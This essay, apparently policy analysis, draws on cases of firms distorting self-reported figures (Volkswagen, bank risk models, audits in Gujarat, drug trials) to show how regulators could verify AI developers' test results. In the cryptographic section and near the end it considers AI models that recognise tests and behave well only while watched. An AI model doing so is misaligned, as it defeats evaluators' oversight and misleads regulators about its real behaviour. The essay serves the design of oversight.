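The developer would first publish a *hash* of the model, a short code calculated from the model's billions of numbers. Any change to those numbers would almost certainly change the code, and nobody can work out the model from it. The regulator would then choose the test questions at random, so the developer couldn't have prepared for those exact ones. After running the test, the developer would supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the model with that hash produced those answers and reveals nothing else about it. Alternatively, the model could run in a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer chip that signs a record of what it ran,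 but the regulator would then have to trust the chip's maker.

This would turn part of a costly-to-fake score into hard evidence. A developer could no longer swap in a specially tuned model for the test, invent the answers or change them afterwards. It also couldn't rerun the test until it got a lucky result, as long as the regulator fixed the questions, settings and number of attempts and accepted only one set of answers. The developer would have to keep supplying proofs after launch to show that customers were getting the same model.

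The technology isn't ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues write that these tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate, and that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the calculation. It wouldn't show that the questions measured the right danger, or that the instructions brought out the model's full ability. If a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, the proof would still certify its score, so the regulator would also need testers who could examine the model itself.

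## What happened when other regulators relied on firms' own scores?

Regulators of cars, banks, factories and medicines have relied on numbers that companies produced themselves or paid someone else to produce. In each industry, somebody later measured at least some of the true values, so there is evidence of how much companies distorted the numbers and some evidence of what stopped them.

### Cars that ran cleaner in the laboratory

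For decades, regulators judged a car's emissions by a laboratory test whose speeds and timings every manufacturer knew in advance. Volkswagen's diesel software detected when a car was being tested and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Most of the cost of faking results this way is in writing the software, because copying it to another car costs almost nothing.

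The Justice Department lists affected American models from 2009 to 2016. Anyone with the right equipment could have exposed them by testing one on the road. Nobody did until 2013, when researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments and measured emissions far above the laboratory results. Motor Authority reported that the software came to light in 2015.

Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties over about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Earlier settlements brought the company's total US cost to about $20 billion, Good Morning America reported. That is roughly $34,000 a car, more than the price of a new diesel Jetta. Suppose cheating had raised Volkswagen's profit by $5,000 a car, or about $3 billion in total.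 By the earlier penalty formula, a 15% chance of paying $20 billion would have made cheating unprofitable. The people who approved the software presumably expected a smaller chance of being penalized or a much smaller bill.

In Europe, much of the distortion was legal. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells, and it too relied on a laboratory test. A manufacturer could improve its result by overinflating the tyres or taping over gaps in the bodywork. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compares the official figures with the fuel that drivers used. According to a Cato Institute summary of the research, 2014 models used on average over 50% more fuel on the road than in the test.

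About 65% of the improvement in the tests since the policy began was false. If the tests showed a 20% improvement, for example, drivers got only about 7%. If a ton of carbon does $40 of harm, the missing reductions were worth $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014.

Drivers could tell from their fuel bills that their cars used more fuel than the ratings indicated, but they had limited reason to complain. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, manufacturers passed on enough of their savings from gaming the test to leave buyers better off, even when the ratings fooled them. The loss fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions.

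In 2017 the EU introduced a more demanding laboratory test, along with road tests for nitrogen oxides. It later required new cars to carry fuel meters. When the European Commission first analysed the meter data, in 2024, it found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their ratings. Plug-in hybrids emitted three and a half times their rated amount, largely because the ratings were based on people charging them far more often than they did. Better measurement seems to have reduced the gap for ordinary cars, but a rating can still be badly wrong because of an assumption in the official test.

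### Banks that graded their own loans

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators would like. The international Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, let large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate reduced the amount of capital the bank needed.

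Supervisors set conditions for accepting these models. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, get approval for it and check it against actual defaults every year. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages as supervisors approved the models.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this gradual change to measure the distortion. Two banks might have lent to the same company, one under the new system and one under the old. Both estimated the company's chance of default, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank needed. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that didn't.

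The gap between the estimates and later defaults was even wider. For the loans they rated safest, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06%, but about 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted each year. Across all the loans under the new system, requirements based on actual defaults would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher for the unsecured part. The loans rated safest accounted for €24.4 billion of that increase.

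Some of this error may have been innocent. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model is most optimistic will tend to win the business, so the winning estimates will be too low on average. But interest rates on loans under the new system were similar to or higher than those on comparable loans under the old one, which suggests that the banks knew the risks. Estimates were also lower at banks short of capital. Behn and colleagues describe banks as having "optimised" the rules, but do not allege fraud.

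The banks seem to have done this in a way that was hard to notice. The problem was worst among new loans. The banks didn't cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, which would have looked suspicious. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time, couldn't see the interest rates, and needed years of data to tell a bad model from bad luck.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower, so they didn't have to wait for defaults. Several banks often share one large loan, and each has to estimate the borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The gap between low-capital and high-capital banks could reach one percentage point, which for a typical loan could change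 the amount that counts towards the capital requirement by a third. The effect was concentrated in loans to privately owned companies, about which outsiders know less. Plosser and Santos note that the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performed badly, so a bank that faked its estimates mainly risked an argument with its supervisor.

Regulators have since reduced their reliance on the models. Behn and colleagues describe reforms, agreed in 2017 as part of Basel III, that set a minimum for the default estimates and limit how far a bank's own models can lower its total requirement. These limits match the earlier advice to respond less strongly to a score that people can distort. The European Central Bank also launched a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models.

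### A penalty for too many bad days

Banks also estimate how much they could lose on their trading, and these estimates are much easier to check. A bank reports a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If it reports $10 million, its losses should be bigger than that on two or three days a year. Regulators count such days, called exceptions, and raise the capital requirement of a bank that has too many. The requirement is 3 times the reported risk for a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year and rises to 4 times for a bank with ten or more.

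On its own, this penalty is capped too low to deter a big enough lie. Suppose a bank reports half of its true risk. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about 30 exceptions a year and face the maximum multiple of 4. But it will only have to hold 4 × ½, or 2, times its true risk, while an honest bank has to hold 3 times. Much of the real deterrent probably comes from supervisors' power to make a bank replace a bad model.

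*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank that reports its risk accurately should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but only 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 between 2007 and 2009.

Turbulent markets could explain that rise without any misreporting, so Begley and colleagues looked at which banks had the exceptions. When a bank's capital fell by a typical amount, it had 1.17 more exceptions the following quarter, after the researchers allowed for differences between banks and for events that affected every bank. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate numbers. A bank that is desperate for capital today may be willing to accept a higher requirement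 next year.

Banks that had just crossed the rule's threshold of five exceptions had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Crossing the threshold brings extra scrutiny and compliance costs, and a bank that already faces both has less to lose from further underreporting.

Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, found that American banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions after a 2013 reform meant to capture their risk better. Sizova also warns that Basel III has halved the penalties for exceptions, but the basic multiple also fell by half, from 3 to 1.5, so ten exceptions still raise a bank's requirement by a third.

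### Auditors chosen by the polluter

The strongest evidence about how to fix such a system comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit an annual audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor caught filing a false report could lose its licence, but regulators rarely checked the reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that honest audits were too expensive to compete. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, but factories paid $480 on average and could buy a report for as little as $200. Auditors saved money by inventing the readings rather than taking them.

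The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, mostly textile factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat $900 from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
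- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but when the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, where a reading looks acceptable without looking too good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

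The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. Some distortion remained, as auditors still put 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeated measurements.

Pollution fell too, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study. The size of this effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting because a few very dirty plants strongly influenced it. Capping the most extreme readings roughly halves the estimate. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations.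 More accurate numbers changed what factories did because the regulator was already willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, and Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract business if auditors weren't assigned at random. But reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped.

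Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require it and let the government bar auditors who falsify data. The rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines, although payment was an important part of the experiment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

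### Drug trials and the people who inspect them

A clinical trial is so expensive that a company may not run one for a drug it expects to fail, as the fee condition predicts. But inventing a patient costs very little. To guard against this, an inspector can compare the data the company submitted with the hospitals' and clinics' own records of each patient.

In 2001 and 2002, the drug company Aventis ran a safety study of an antibiotic called Ketek with about 24,000 patients. It paid doctors for each patient they enrolled. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Alabama, enrolled more than 400, at $400 each. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited her in 2002 and found serious problems with her data. She later pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. The FDA set the study aside, but approved the drug in 2004 after considering reports from countries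 where patients were already taking it. Doctors then reported severe liver injuries, and in 2007 the FDA withdrew its approval of two of the drug's three uses.

In this case the person who faked the data earned a fee for each patient and did not need the drug to succeed. A regulator that worries only about the applicant's motives could miss this kind of fraud. AI developers also pay contractors to run tests, and a contractor may invent results to save work.

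In 2014, French inspectors examined trials that GVK Biosciences, a contractor in Hyderabad, had run to show that generic medicines behaved in the body like the originals. They found that staff had manipulated volunteers' heart tracings, apparently over at least five years. In 2015, the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines that depended on the contractor's trials, although it had no evidence that any of them were harmful or ineffective. The companies that sold them lost sales because the contractor had falsified data, which gave every drug company a reason to watch its contractors more closely.

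Cases like these don't show how common falsification is. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over several years. Inspectors often choose sites that enrolled unusually many patients, so they are more likely to visit the site of a large fraud than if they chose sites at random. A few invented patients at an ordinary clinic could easily escape notice.

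### How soon did the truth come out, and what could it cost?

| Case | When could someone check? | When did someone check? | Could the penalty exceed the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen in the United States | From the first sale | About five years later | Yes, and it probably did |
| European fuel ratings | Within weeks, from fuel use | Years later, mostly by researchers | No, where the methods were legal |
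| Banks' default estimates | After several years of defaults | After several years | Unlikely, with no set penalty |
| Banks' trading risk | The next day | Routinely | Not under the formula alone |
| Gujarat's pollution audits | Within days | Rarely, until the experiment | Yes, for a plant that the regulator closed |
| Drug trials | At any inspection of the records | At a small share of sites | Yes, through prison or loss of approval |

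Being able to check firms' claims quickly wasn't enough to keep firms honest. A second visit to a Gujarat factory would have revealed the truth, but for 13 years hardly anyone made one. Regulators routinely checked the banks' trading estimates, but the penalty grew too slowly with the size of the lie. Volkswagen faced a penalty many times its likely gain, but only after years in which no one had looked.

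The threat of a large fine didn't keep Volkswagen honest either. Under the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the maximum criminal fine was twice the gain or twice the loss from the crime, whichever was greater. If a convicted company keeps its gain and pays a fine twice as large, lying is still profitable on average unless the chance of conviction is at least 50%. Civil penalties and payments to customers imposed much of the cost on Volkswagen that the criminal fine alone couldn't.

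These cases may exaggerate how much companies usually distort their numbers, because researchers and prosecutors look where they suspect a problem. The Gujarat study is less open to this objection because it covered all the eligible plants in two regions. Even there, most readings that showed compliance were true.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

A developer that exaggerates an AI model's ordinary abilities, such as writing software, can expect somebody to notice fairly soon. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* reports that independent checks arrive weeks to months after a release, which is a longer wait than for a bank's trading losses but a much shorter one than for losses on its loans.

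The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to check. Suppose a developer puts it at 0.1% a year and the true figure is 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% at the developer's figure and 90% at the true one, so ten quiet years would be weak evidence of which figure was correct. Bank supervisors had the same difficulty with very safe borrowers, even though they had many thousands of loans to learn from. A regulator also can't wait for a catastrophe to test the estimate when the harm would be irreversible.

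The closest equivalent to a road test would be to observe a model in ordinary use. Kovařík and colleagues compare an AI model that recognises tests to Volkswagen's software, and such a model would probably show its usual behaviour only when it didn't detect that it was being checked. The product also has to stay the same. The researchers in West Virginia could test a Volkswagen years after it left the factory, but *Auditing a Moving Target* found that none of six AI providers guaranteed to keep a particular model unchanged. A regulator would have to keep its own sealed copy or require the developer to keep one.

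Gujarat's method of repeating a random share of the measurements could work for AI, since a regulator can rerun a test in days if it has the model. But access to models is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, and only the EU's AI Act clearly gives a regulator the power to require it.

The six companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors, as Stan reported in December. This new arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat. Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for textile plants, because few organisations can examine a frontier model and some have closer ties to particular developers. The government could still pay auditors from a common fund and have a second team repeat part of each audit.

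Most penalties for false AI reports are closer to the banks' than to Volkswagen's. The $1 million cap in California's SB 53 is tiny compared with the revenue from a frontier launch. The maximum under the EU's AI Act, 3% of turnover, could exceed the gain from a small release but perhaps not from a major one. In the United States, the rule that allowed a fine of twice Volkswagen's gain applies to federal crimes generally, so it could apply to a developer convicted of lying to government testers. Prosecutors would have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false, which is hard when a low score could just as easily come from a half-hearted test.

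Regulators could also use the method that researchers used to catch banks, comparing numbers that ought to agree. Unlike banks that share a loan, AI developers don't normally have a model in common to score, but a regulator could give one to several companies' testing teams and see whose results were consistently low. It could also compare a developer's safety reports with the figures the company uses for its own decisions, much as interest rates showed what banks thought of their borrowers. Zinner's comparison of Anthropic's share prospectus with its model documentation shows outsiders can already do some of this. The most revealing figures are probably internal, such as the risk estimates a company uses to decide how much to spend on security. But developers would have a reason to adjust those figures too once they knew the regulator was reading them.
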